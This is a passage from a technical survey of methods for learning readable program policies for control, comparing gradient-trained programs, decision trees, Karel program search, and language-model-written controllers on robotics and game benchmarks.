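| Task | Neural policy | Qiu and Zhu's program | Copied program | VIPER tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,752 | 5,178 | 3,672 | 1,714 |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 3,535 | 1,646 | 2,995 |
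| HalfCheetah | 14,627 | 10,773 | 3,569 | 2,810 |
| Ant | 5,786 | 5,680 | 4,875 | 3,504 |

Blending alone does not explain why these programs outperformed the copied programs, which also had blended branches. It may explain part of their lead over the trees, which had hard branches. The programs have few branches, but each controller can contain many numbers. Walker2d has 17 inputs and six motor commands, so a single controller contains 108 numbers.

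In four harder tasks, the controllers mix ready-made skills, such as "walk left" or "jump", each of which is a trained neural network. The scores here are the final distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance, so lower is better:

| Task | Program with skills | Neural mixer with skills | Copied program with skills | Program without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze with three possible goals | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
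| Four-legged robot, random goal | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Running robot with hurdles | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Most of the success depends on the skills, which nobody can read. The program only sets how strongly each skill acts, and sometimes it does little of that. One program that clears the hurdles always mixes 95% "run forward" with 5% "jump". A program for the robot arm has three branches, but only one is ever active.

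In three of the four tasks, the search (steps 1 to 4) took less experience than training the final program's structure from scratch would have, even if that structure had been known in advance. In the maze it took twice as much, 8 million steps of experience against 4 million.

Qiu and Zhu added a planner for tasks in which heading straight for the goal leads to a dead end. A person supplies a coarse grid map and states how each skill moves the robot on it, Z3 finds a shortest route, and the method trains one program for each leg. In a task where the robot must push a block out of its way, the method reached the goal in 94% of runs, compared with 46% for HIRO, a neural method that plans in subgoals. HIRO had no map, so the comparison partly measures the value of the map.

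### Using networks to judge unfinished programs

A search can also build programs rule by rule and use neural networks only to decide which unfinished program to work on next. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, NEAR (neural admissible relaxation). NEAR fills every gap in an unfinished program with a neural network, trains the combination and measures its error. A large enough network can approximate any code that might fill the gap, so this error is roughly a lower limit on the error of every finished version.

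NEAR adds that error to the cost of the grammar rules used so far, which penalizes complicated programs, and always continues with the program that has the lowest total. Suppose unfinished program A has a rule cost of 0.10 and an error of 0.30, for a total of 0.40, while B has 0.20 and 0.05, for a total of 0.25. The search continues with B, and the best finished version of B has a rule cost of 0.30 and an error of 0.08, for a total of 0.38. The search can now stop without finishing A, because no version of A can score below 0.40.

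If the networks overestimate the lower limit by at most ε, the result is within ε of the best possible total. In practice nobody knows ε, because training may end before a network reaches its smallest possible error.

Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on classifying recorded behavior, not on control. One program identified which basketball player had the ball with an F1 score of 0.918, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. A program found by trying candidates in order of complexity scored 0.857, and a recurrent neural network scored 0.950. For detecting when one mouse sniffs another, raising the penalty on complexity eightfold reduced the program's depth from eight to two and its F1 score from 0.46 to 0.22.

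The search would be harder for control policies. A classifier trains on a fixed set of labeled recordings, but a policy's actions affect which states it encounters, so each unfinished program would need its own reinforcement learning run. Shah and colleagues leave control to future work.

### Training a hard decision tree directly

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured how much is lost in conversion and proposed a method, SYMPOL, that avoids this loss. They compared it with soft decision trees, in which every node blends its two branches. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls such trees less interpretable because each split combines several inputs and every decision uses the whole tree. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time along a single path.

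The table gives average returns, where higher is better:

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | Pendulum | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −310 | −124 |
| Soft tree after conversion to an ordinary tree | 128 | −205 | −1,343 | −221 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | −191 | 241 |
| Tree of depth 8 copied from the network | 476 | −75 | −854 | −150 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −323 | −57 |

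On CartPole, the soft tree earned the maximum score and lost three quarters of it on conversion.

SYMPOL keeps the tree hard throughout training. Each node tests only the input with the largest weight and rounds the sigmoid to 0 or 1, so only one branch counts. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training step ignores it when calculating the gradient, which is called a straight-through operator. In the example with x = 0.5 and a steepness of 1, the policy outputs exactly 1, while the training step uses the blend's slope of 0.47. This slope is wrong, since moving the threshold slightly doesn't change the output, but it shows which way a larger move would change it.

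Training a hard tree is less stable than training a network, because a change near the root can send many states down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects increasing amounts of experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also trains an ordinary neural network to estimate returns, but the finished policy does not need this network.

The trees had 50 nodes on average after pruning. SYMPOL had no conversion loss, but it still scored far below the neural network on LunarLander. The experiment does not show whether a small tree cannot express a good landing policy or training failed to find one.

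Marton and colleagues also inspected a tree that had learned to cross a small grid with lava in it. The tree only followed the wall and avoided the lava. It had no rule for finding the goal and didn't need one, because the goal was always in the same corner. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that looks for the goal.

### Searching a learned space of programs

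The relaxations above require every part of the language to be smooth, which rules out loops that repeat a whole number of times. LEAPS, the method from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, keeps such loops and represents each program as a vector of numbers.

Its test domain is Karel, a simulated robot on a grid that can move ahead, turn, and pick up or put down markers. The robot senses only whether the neighboring squares are clear and whether its own square has a marker. The language has "if", "while" and "repeat". At each step, a Karel program continues from where it stopped instead of starting again from the top, so the robot's place in the program serves as a memory.

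LEAPS first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns a program into a vector and a decoder turns the vector back into a program. The training set is 35,000 random programs that have nothing to do with any particular task. Training has three goals:

- **Same text:** the decoder should reproduce the original program.
- **Same behavior:** the reproduced program should take the same actions as the original. The score is the share of steps before the first difference, so two four-step runs that differ at the third step score 0.5.
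- **Predictable behavior:** a third network should be able to predict the program's actions from the vector and the current state.

The goals that concern behavior should place programs that act alike close together even if their texts differ, as with "repeat 2 times: move" and "move, move".

After the autoencoder is trained, LEAPS searches its latent space for each task with the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of vectors at random, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and shifts the next batch toward the vectors whose programs received the highest reward. The autoencoder doesn't need to be retrained for a new task.

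LEAPS did better than neural policies on several Karel tasks, as the table in the next part shows. In two tasks, programs it found on small grids kept their perfect scores on 100 by 100 grids, where the neural policies scored almost nothing. Rajabpour and colleagues later retested the neural baselines, however. LEAPS did badly on Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every square. The program for that task is longer and more complex than most of the random programs the autoencoder learned from.

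### Changing the programs themselves

*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) tested whether the learned space helps at all by comparing LEAPS and its successor HPRL with hill climbing on the programs themselves. HPRL combines several decoded programs into a longer one.

Hill climbing starts from a random program and makes 250 variants. For each variant, it removes a random part of the program and generates a new part from the grammar, much like mutation in genetic programming. It moves to the best variant if that one earns more than the current program, and otherwise starts again from a new random program. The search ends after a million program evaluations. These are the average returns, with a maximum of 1:

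| Task | Neural policy | LEAPS | HPRL | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | – | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
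| Seeder | – | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Snake | – | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

In DoorKey, the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal there. LEAPS and HPRL always stopped at the first reward. The learned space contains better programs, but neither method's search found them.

Part of LEAPS's weakness came from its search algorithm. When Carvalho and colleagues tried a different algorithm in a learned space, it scored 1.00 on the first six tasks and on Seeder, but only 0.50 on DoorKey and 0.26 on Snake. They then ran hill climbing from 10,000 random starting points per task, both in the learned space and over the programs themselves. Searches over the programs were always at least as likely to reach a given return, and often much more likely.

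One reason is that the learned space has continuous coordinates, but the programs they decode to are still discrete. A small step can decode to the same program, which leaves the return unchanged, or to a different one, which can change the return abruptly, so the search still has no gradient to follow. Neighbors in the learned space also behave no more alike than programs that differ by one mutation, although the autoencoder was meant to make neighbors behave similarly.

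The result comes from one small domain, with programs of at most 45 symbols and no randomness in the robot's movements or sensors. Hill climbing also uses some of the same prior knowledge as LEAPS, because it generates new parts with the probabilities that LEAPS used for its random programs. For example, half of all actions are "move". A language model can supply much richer knowledge about which programs are plausible.

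### Training a network to write formulas

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) introduces deep symbolic policy, a method that trains a recurrent neural network to write control formulas one symbol at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, such as a plus sign, a constant or a sensor reading. The method samples a batch of formulas, runs each one as a policy, and adjusts the network so that symbols from successful formulas become more likely. Only the probabilities change smoothly. The formulas themselves are always discrete, so nothing is lost in converting a continuous program to a discrete one.

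*Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, 2019) introduced the training rule, called a risk-seeking policy gradient, to find formulas that fit data. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the best formula matters, so the rule trains the network only on the top-scoring part of each batch. Suppose one version of the network writes four formulas that each score 60, and another writes three that score 0 and one that scores 200. The second version is more useful, even though its average is 50 and the first's is 60.

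A robot with several motors needs one formula per motor, and searching for all of them at once is much harder than searching for one. The method therefore starts with a trained neural policy. It finds a formula for one motor while the neural policy controls the others, fixes that formula, and moves on to the next motor until every motor has a formula.

Across eight standard tasks, the formulas ranked better on average and had a better average normalized return than seven neural reinforcement learning algorithms, though they did not necessarily do best on every task.

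### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What it needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Zhu | A language whose parts are all smooth; for the harder tasks, trained skills | A chain of conditions with blended branches |
| NEAR | A smooth language and labeled data | A classifier, also with blended branches |
| SYMPOL | Ordinary reinforcement learning | A decision tree with hard branches |
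| LEAPS | A large set of random programs and a simulator to run them in | A program with loops |
| Hill climbing | A fast simulator | A program with loops |
| Deep symbolic policy | A simulator; for several motors, a trained neural policy | One formula per motor |

The need for a fast simulator is a serious limit for robots. Hill climbing on Karel ran each program from 16 starting positions, so a million evaluations required up to 16 million runs. Gradient methods also need a lot of experience, but Qiu and Zhu's robot arm needed only about 300,000 steps once it had its skills.

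A policy without loops can still repeat an action for as long as its condition holds, because the policy runs again at every step. Qiu and Zhu tested this on the parking task from Inala and colleagues, which requires repeated back-and-forth moves. Their loop-free program succeeded in all 500 test runs, and a neural policy succeeded in 83%. They could not compare their program with the original state machines because the code was not available. Rerunning the policy is not enough for a task such as "move ahead five squares, then turn" if every square looks the same, because the robot has to remember how far it has gone.

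## Policy programs written by language models

Hill climbing changes Karel programs at random, which is one reason it can need a million attempts. A language model trained on human code can instead propose whole programs or sensible changes. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), a study of steel rolling, describes the language model as replacing the hand-designed methods that older program searches used to propose programs.

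The programs are usually in Python, so nobody has to design a small language first. A blind search through Python would fail because almost no random string of its symbols is a valid program. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, 2024) explains that a language model avoids most of these invalid strings and favors short, readable code because it learned from code that people wrote. The model can also use feedback in words, such as a note that a spacecraft tilts before it crashes, whereas the older searches used only numbers.

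### Writing a program once from an instruction

The first well-known system of this kind used no reward at all. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, gave a language model a command in English and had it write code for a robot. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, names the functions available and shows a few earlier commands with matching code. For the command "move rightwards until you see the apple", the model wrote a loop equivalent to this:

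```
while no apple is in view:
    sideways speed = 0.1
```

The language model's code calls functions that people supplied to detect objects and set the robot's velocity. The detector relies on a neural network. When told to repeat the previous task faster, to the left and with a banana, the model changed the velocity from 0.1 to −0.2, reversing the direction and doubling the speed. If the code calls a function that does not exist, the system has the model write that function too. Generating missing functions this way raised the best model's pass rate on 37 robot programming problems from 81% to 95%.

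In a simulation with colored blocks and bowls, the programs succeeded in 80% of multi-step tasks and 62% of spatial tasks when both the command and the objects were new. CLIPort, a neural policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, almost never succeeded at these tasks. CLIPort did better than the programs on spatial tasks it had seen in training, succeeding in 97% of them compared with 89% for the programs.

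The model writes each program once, and the robot runs it untested. The loop above never ends if there is no apple. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance whether a program is correct. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, that such code may contain unsafe sequences of actions or ignore physical limits. The later systems in this section run each program, score it and keep searching.

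### Giving hill climbing a better start

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) kept the small Karel language and used OpenAI's GPT-4 only to write the starting programs for their method, LLM-GS.

Language models have had little Karel code to learn from, so they often break its grammar. The prompt presents Karel's sensors and actions as Python functions and lists the restrictions, such as a ban on variables. GPT-4 then writes Python, which a converter translates into Karel. On the StairClimber task, 89% of the resulting programs were valid, compared with 45% when GPT-4 wrote Karel directly. This approach gave the most valid programs on nine of ten tasks.

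Hill climbing then starts from the best of these programs. The number of variants it tries per step, k, grows during the search:

log₂ k = 5 + 6r

Here r rises from 0 to 1, so k starts at 32, reaches 256 when r is 0.5, and ends at 2,048. A good starting program may need only a small repair, so the search widens only if narrower attempts fail.

Starting from GPT-4's programs sped up the search on DoorKey, a task where the robot must pick up a marker to open a second room. These programs already had one stage for each room but moved the robot badly, and the best scored about 0.63 out of 1. Hill climbing fixed the movement and solved the task after about 500,000 program evaluations, while the older methods had not converged on a solution after a million. Each evaluation runs the program from 32 starting situations, so even the faster search needed about 16 million runs.

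Liu and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 improve its own earlier programs, which they gave it along with scores or records of what the robot did. The gains largely stopped after two rounds of revision.

### Leaving every revision to the model

Bosio and Mueller did without a separate search over program parts. Their prompt contains two of the best programs so far and asks for a better one. The system runs the new program in a simulator, stores it if it scores well, and repeats. It keeps ten separate populations so that a dead end in one does not stop the others. For a pendulum that must swing up and balance, the search returned a seven-line program equivalent to this:

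```
if |angle from upright| < 0.5 then
    5 × angle − 0.9 × angular velocity
else full force in the direction of motion
```

The second branch pumps energy into the swing, and the first catches the pendulum near the top. A run took about 10,000 programs and 10 hours on one graphics processor. Designing the reward also took some trial and error, because many programs just kept the pendulum spinning.

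The program for a second task, catching a ball on a string in a cup, contained tests that could never be true. For example, it checked whether the cup was beyond 0.8, although the cup cannot move past 0.25. Bosio and Mueller removed these tests by hand. They also noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup and added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is above it. In 10,000 trials, the edited program missed the ball much less often.

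Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its exact numbers. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, therefore had the system replace every number in a new program with a parameter and run 100 rounds of numerical search before scoring it. With the same computing time, rewards rose on all five tasks (the maximum is 1,000):

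| Task | Language model chooses the numbers | Numerical search fits them |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged runner | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot | 34 | 153 |

All the programs have fewer than 35 lines. But the numerical search can move a threshold so far that its condition no longer has any effect. One program adjusts the cup only if an absolute value is greater than −12.071, which is always true.

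### Feedback in words and pictures

A score alone does not show why a program did badly. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra information helps on Lunar Lander, a standard task in which the policy lands a spacecraft. With about 45 requests to the same language model, two simpler prompting methods reached average rewards of 9 and 6. A third method, which added statistics from the runs, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, reached 67. People supplied the hints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

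After about 200 requests, the third method returned a 59-line program that landed successfully in 70% of runs. A neural policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded in 60% after a similar amount of experience, about a million steps. Each score during the search came from ten test runs. If these success rates did too, they differ by one landing. The neural policy's average reward was much higher, 214 against the program's 144.

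*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents MLES, which adds images to the search. After each run, MLES combines frames from the run into an image, and a language model that accepts images uses this image to look for the fault and revise the code. The table compares MLES with PPO and with the same search without images, all with the same number of runs. A Lunar Lander score above 1 means a safe landing in every situation, and a Car Racing score of 100 means completing every track.

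| Policy | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, new situations | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Search without images | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

Both program searches started from existing programs and used 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Without a starting program, MLES reached a training score of 0.67 on Lunar Lander with GPT-4o-mini and 1.01 with GPT-5-mini, a newer small model.

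### Code to Control: learning to play from a few episodes

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, used much less experience. For games with a few possible actions, their method works like this:

1. The language model receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and velocities, the possible actions, and general advice on writing controllers. It gets no rules of the game and no demonstration.
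2. It writes a program, which plays one episode.
3. It receives that program, a record of the episode and the score, and writes a new version.
4. After 20 episodes, the system returns the program with the best score.

In Pong, one program moved the paddle toward the ball's current position and stopped within 8 pixels of it. The paddle kept arriving late, and the program scored −8. The next version scored +18 out of a possible 21:

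```
target = ball's position + 5 × ball's velocity
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels above the target → down
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels below the target → up
otherwise → stay
```

Only vertical positions matter. If the ball is at 100 and moves down 3 pixels per step, the old program aims for 100 and the new one for 115. The prompt had already advised acting on where things are going, so the model did not have to work out this principle from the record alone. The revision also halved the tolerance, so the jump in score does not come from prediction alone.

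Ahmed and colleagues tested their programs on six Atari games, with three runs per game. In all six games, the programs scored higher than PPO trained for 100,000 steps. Compared with PPO trained for 20 million steps, they scored higher on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The Pong program took 25,312 steps and seven requests to the language model. Each run's score comes from its best single episode, which overstates a program's usual performance if luck affects the game.

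The programs are also fast. These are median times to choose one action:

| Method | Time per action |
|---|---|
| Code to Control | 11.4 microseconds |
| PPO | 76.5 microseconds |
| WorldCoder, which writes a program to simulate the game and plans with it | 46 milliseconds |
| ReAct, which asks a language model for every action | 1.29 seconds |

An Atari game shows a new frame about every 17 milliseconds, so the programs and PPO can easily keep up, but the other two cannot if they must act on every frame.

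Revisions often made programs worse. In 72% of the 360 episodes, the score was below the best so far in that run, and in 28% it fell by more than a quarter from the episode before. The 72% is only a little better than chance. If 20 scores came in random order without ties, an average of 82% would be below the best so far, because the nth score has a 1/n chance of being the best so far. The best program came at a median of episode 5, which suggests that most of the progress happened early and that later revisions mostly brought no further improvement. Every program ran without crashing, so the problem was bad strategy rather than faulty code. The method always revises the latest program, even if an earlier one was better.

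### Refitting a program when the physics changes

In Flappy Bird, a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. After 21,419 steps of experience, Code to Control found a program that survived the full 20,000-step test. PPO needed 2 million steps of experience to play about as well.

Ahmed and colleagues then changed the game's physics in eight ways. The programs from all three runs still survived the full test with stronger gravity, added drag, a narrower gap, or a rise in gravity partway through. In five other cases a program failed, and the researchers refitted its numbers to the changed game without altering its structure. Refitting restored full survival in three cases and helped in the other two.

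Refitting did not work when gravity was reversed. The program makes the bird flap when it is below certain heights, and refitting can change those heights but cannot change "below" to "above". The wall follower had the same problem with a grammar that allowed only "above".

### Continuous control with a fitted matrix

A walking robot needs a number for each motor, not a choice among a few actions. Here the language model writes only a feature map φ, a list of quantities calculated from the observation o and the time step t. A numerical search fits a matrix of weights W, and the action is

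a = clip(Wφ(o, t))

Each motor's command is a weighted sum of the features, and "clip" keeps it within the motor's limits. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, and three features have the values 0.5, −1 and 0.8. With weights of 0.6, −0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.08 = 1.28, which "clip" reduces to 1. The method rescales the features to similar sizes first, because the search changes all weights by similar amounts.

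For the HalfCheetah runner, the feature map has 14 terms, including the body's height and pitch, its forward speed, the summed joint angles of each leg, and two clock signals such as sin(0.3t). The runner has six motors, so W contains 6 × 14 = 84 weights.

The language model writes the terms after receiving 40 examples of what random actions do. Augmented random search then fits W by trying small random changes in opposite directions and moving toward those that give higher reward. The model writes six feature maps independently, and the system keeps the best of the fitted controllers. Unlike in the games, the model never revises a feature map in response to its score.

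The next table gives returns on four tasks. GIF-MCTS, like WorldCoder, writes a simulation and plans with it, while the "perfect planner" plans with the real simulator. The last column repeats results for Qiu and Zhu's blended programs from the previous section.

| Task | Code to Control | GIF-MCTS | Perfect planner | Qiu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −87 | 893 | 10,773 |
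| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 229 | 3,535 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 335 | 5,178 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 448 | 1,305 | 5,680 |

Code to Control did better than both simulation-writing methods on nine of ten tasks, and better than the perfect planner on six. But Qiu and Zhu's programs, which were trained with gradients, scored about three to six times as high. The two studies may have used different versions of the tasks, so the comparison is rough.

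Robots can also earn some of these returns with little walking, because Hopper and Walker2d give a reward for every step the robot stays upright. Hopper moved only 1.5 meters and Walker2d 3.1 meters, while HalfCheetah ran 213 meters in 1,000 steps. A humanoid robot earned a return of 473 while moving slightly backward.

### Coding agents that run their own experiments

A coding agent is a language model that can also run code, read the results and decide what to try next. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 28 simulated tasks in which a robot must choose both what to do and exactly how to move. For example, it may have to clear obstacles before grasping an object. Each agent had a task description, a simulator and a budget of $20. Its finished program was then tested in 100 new situations without the agent's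 help.

On the 16 tasks for which conventional planners with hand-written models and skills were available, those planners succeeded in 47% of situations on average. Programs written by OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 95% when it used GPT-6 Astra and 56% when it used GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5 succeeded in 82%.

The study also shows how much depends on the way a language model works on a program. These are Opus 5's average success rates over all 28 tasks:

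| How Opus 5 wrote the program | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with the simulator's source code | 7% |
| Revisions after fixed error reports, with the source code | 28% |
| Own experiments, without the source code | 74% |
| Own experiments, with the source code | 84% |

The experiments account for only part of the gap between the second and third rows, because the first two methods ran with the model's extended reasoning switched off.

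In one task, the simulator did not report the position of the robot's hand. The agent had the robot hold a cube, moved the arm and compared the cube's reported positions with its own calculations. Fitting six numbers reduced the typical error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimeters.

Experiments do not guarantee that a program generalizes. In a sorting task, Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in the simulator's list. This worked with four cubes and failed every time with twenty. With the source code, the programs could read each cube's correct bin, and success rose from 43% to 95%.

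### Comparison with older synthesis

| Method | Language | What people supply | Finished program | Experience for one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDPS | Small | Sketch, trained network | Two or three PID controllers | Network's training, then the programs' laps |
| Hill climbing | Karel | Grammar with probabilities | Up to 45 symbols | Up to a million programs, 16 runs each |
| LLM-GS | Karel | Description of task and language | A Karel program | About 500,000 programs, 32 runs each (DoorKey) |
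| Bosio and Mueller | Python | Starting program, tuned reward | 7 lines (pendulum) | About 10,000 programs |
| Code to Control | Python | List of objects, general advice | About 20 lines (Pong) | 25,312 steps (Pong) |
| Coding agents | Python | Description, simulator | Any length | Whatever $20 allows |

These methods cannot be ranked by how much experience they need, because the tasks differ too much. Code to Control needed little experience in Pong, while the method of Guo and colleagues needed as much as PPO in Lunar Lander.

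Programs written by language models can be as short as older ones, but they contain dead code. The printed Flappy Bird program has three tests of the bird's speed, but does nothing whether they are true or false. Evolved programs also contained dead code.

Verma and colleagues' racing programs depended on a sketch. None of the Python systems needs a formal sketch, but a prompt can partly serve the same purpose. Code to Control, for example, recommends "a small number of clear cases over one elaborate expression" in its prompt. For robots, the formula clip(Wφ) is a sketch in which the language model fills in φ and the numerical search fills in W.

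Small languages still have the clear advantage of being easier to translate for a prover. One translation rule for each grammar rule covers every program the search can return, including those from LLM-GS. Python is much larger, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no procedure can verify arbitrary programs in a full programming language.

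A particular Python program may still be easy to check. The Pong program contains only comparisons and simple arithmetic, so the Z3 solver could handle its decisions directly. The Flappy Bird program sorts and loops over a list of pipes, so somebody would first have to limit the list's length. The HalfCheetah controller uses sines, cosines and hyperbolic tangents, which would need approximations. Guo and colleagues say people can formally verify their 59-line programs, but report no proof.

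### Is a fitted feature map still readable?

Names and comments make Python easy to read, but they can be wrong. In Bosio and colleagues' program for a two-legged runner, the observation is eight positions followed by nine velocities. The program stores the fourth to sixth values as "vel", although all three are positions. It still runs correctly because names don't affect its behavior, but a reader who trusts them will misunderstand it. Hu, Tong and colleagues asked 20 computer science graduate students to review programs from MLES. The students said they could understand the programs, but this is weaker evidence than a test of whether they could predict what the programs do.

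Each term in the HalfCheetah feature map is readable on its own, such as the ones that measure forward speed or the body's pitch. But how the controller responds to the terms depends on the 84 weights, which are not in the code that the language model wrote. Working out a single action by hand means evaluating 14 terms, rescaling them and doing 84 multiplications. Under Hein and colleagues' complexity measure, the weighted sum for one motor scores 55 even if each term counts as a single variable, compared with 17 for the whole CartPole program.

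Ahmed and colleagues found that the larger weights mostly belong to terms for the robot's current state, not to the clock signals, so the robot does not simply repeat a fixed rhythm. Individual weights are harder to interpret because the terms overlap. Forward speed, for example, appears both alone and multiplied by pitch, so its effect on a motor depends on two weights and the current pitch.

The feature map also doesn't reduce the number of weights much. HalfCheetah has 17 sensor readings and six motor outputs, so a matrix applied directly to the readings would have 102 weights. Random search can fit such matrices well enough to compete with neural policies on this kind of task, but Ahmed and colleagues did not include a matrix policy of this kind in their comparison. Their results therefore do not show how much the readable terms contribute to performance.

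## What restricting a policy to a program costs in performance

A program can earn less than a neural network for two reasons. Either the language contains no program as good as the best network, or it contains one and the search failed to find it. Let N\* be the return of the best possible network, P\* the return of the best program in the language, and P the return of the program that a search actually finds. Then

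N\* − P = (N\* − P\*) + (P\* − P)

The first bracket is the representation gap and the second is the search gap. The steering example used to explain PROPEL shows both. The robot should steer 3 degrees in one situation and 1 degree in the other, but the language allows only a single constant k. The cost is 0 when the angles can be chosen freely, 3 with the best k, and 4 with the k obtained by copying a perfect policy. The representation gap is therefore 3 and the search gap is 1.

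In most real tasks nobody knows P\*, because there are too many programs to try. Nobody knows N\* either. An experiment compares the program with a network that someone trained, and that network's return, N, may also fall short of the best possible. The measured difference is

N − P = (N\* − P\*) + (P\* − P) − (N\* − N)

If training had produced a steering network with a cost of 5, the copied program would have beaten it by 1, even though the program's language is more limited. A large enough network can approximate almost any rule that maps the current observation to an action. When a simple program of this kind beats a network, it is probably because training did not find a good enough network.

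### How much better search recovered

If a new search method finds a better program in the same language, the older method's search gap is at least the difference in return between the two programs. On the Karel grid tasks the maximum return is 1, so a program that scores 1 shows that the representation gap on that task is zero. LEAPS scored 0.45 on Harvester, and hill climbing later scored 1.00 in the same language, so the 0.55 that LEAPS lost was all due to its search.

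The racing programs of 2018 took 13% longer per lap than the neural policy on one track and 45% longer on the other. Each figure is the sum of both gaps. The next table shows how far programs in two later studies fell short of the neural policy, both with a search that copies a finished network and with a better search. The first three rows compare NDPS with PROPEL in seconds per lap, and the others compare copied programs with Qiu and Zhu's directly trained ones in points of return.

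| Task | Shortfall when copying a network | Shortfall with better search | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 29.4 s | 14.9 s | 50% |
| E-Road | 37.1 s | 29.5 s | 21% |
| Aalborg | 62.2 s | 46.2 s | 26% |
| Walker2d | 1,080 | none | all |
| Hopper | 1,988 | 99 | 95% |
| Ant | 911 | 106 | 88% |
| HalfCheetah | 11,058 | 3,854 | 65% |

The racing rows are less certain, because PROPEL started from a hand-written controller and the median lap times partly reflect crash rates. Qiu and Zhu attribute the shortfall of copied programs to the difference between what networks and programs can express. But their own results suggest that this difference makes copying a network a poor way to find good programs, even though the language contains programs nearly as good as the network, at least for three of the four robots.

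The rest of each shortfall could come from limits on what the programs can express or from the difficulty of fitting them. On Aalborg, Verma and colleagues' regression trees came within 9 seconds of the neural policy. Trees may be able to express faster driving than PID programs can, or they may be easier to fit.

### Walking robots that need only weighted sums

Some tasks need only a very simple policy language. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) tested linear policies on standard robot models in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In a linear policy, each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, with no conditions and no hidden layers. The weights came from augmented random search, which Code to Control later used for its own weights.

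The table compares the best average returns with those of soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the strongest neural methods of the time:

| Task | Simulator steps | Linear policy | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 |

On Walker2d, the linear policy had reached 894 after 1 million steps, while the neural method PPO had reached about 3,500. The linear policy trailed mostly because the search had not yet found good weights, since the same kind of policy later passed 4,000. On HalfCheetah, the linear form itself is probably too limited. Qiu and Zhu's programs, which combine several weighted-sum controllers, scored 10,773 on that task, although the two studies may have used different versions of it.

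As in the Code to Control tests, the bonus for staying upright inflates some returns. A simulated humanoid can collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Until Mania and colleagues removed this bonus from training, random search kept finding policies that stood still. They also set the humanoid's target at 6,000 points, which it cannot reach by standing still.

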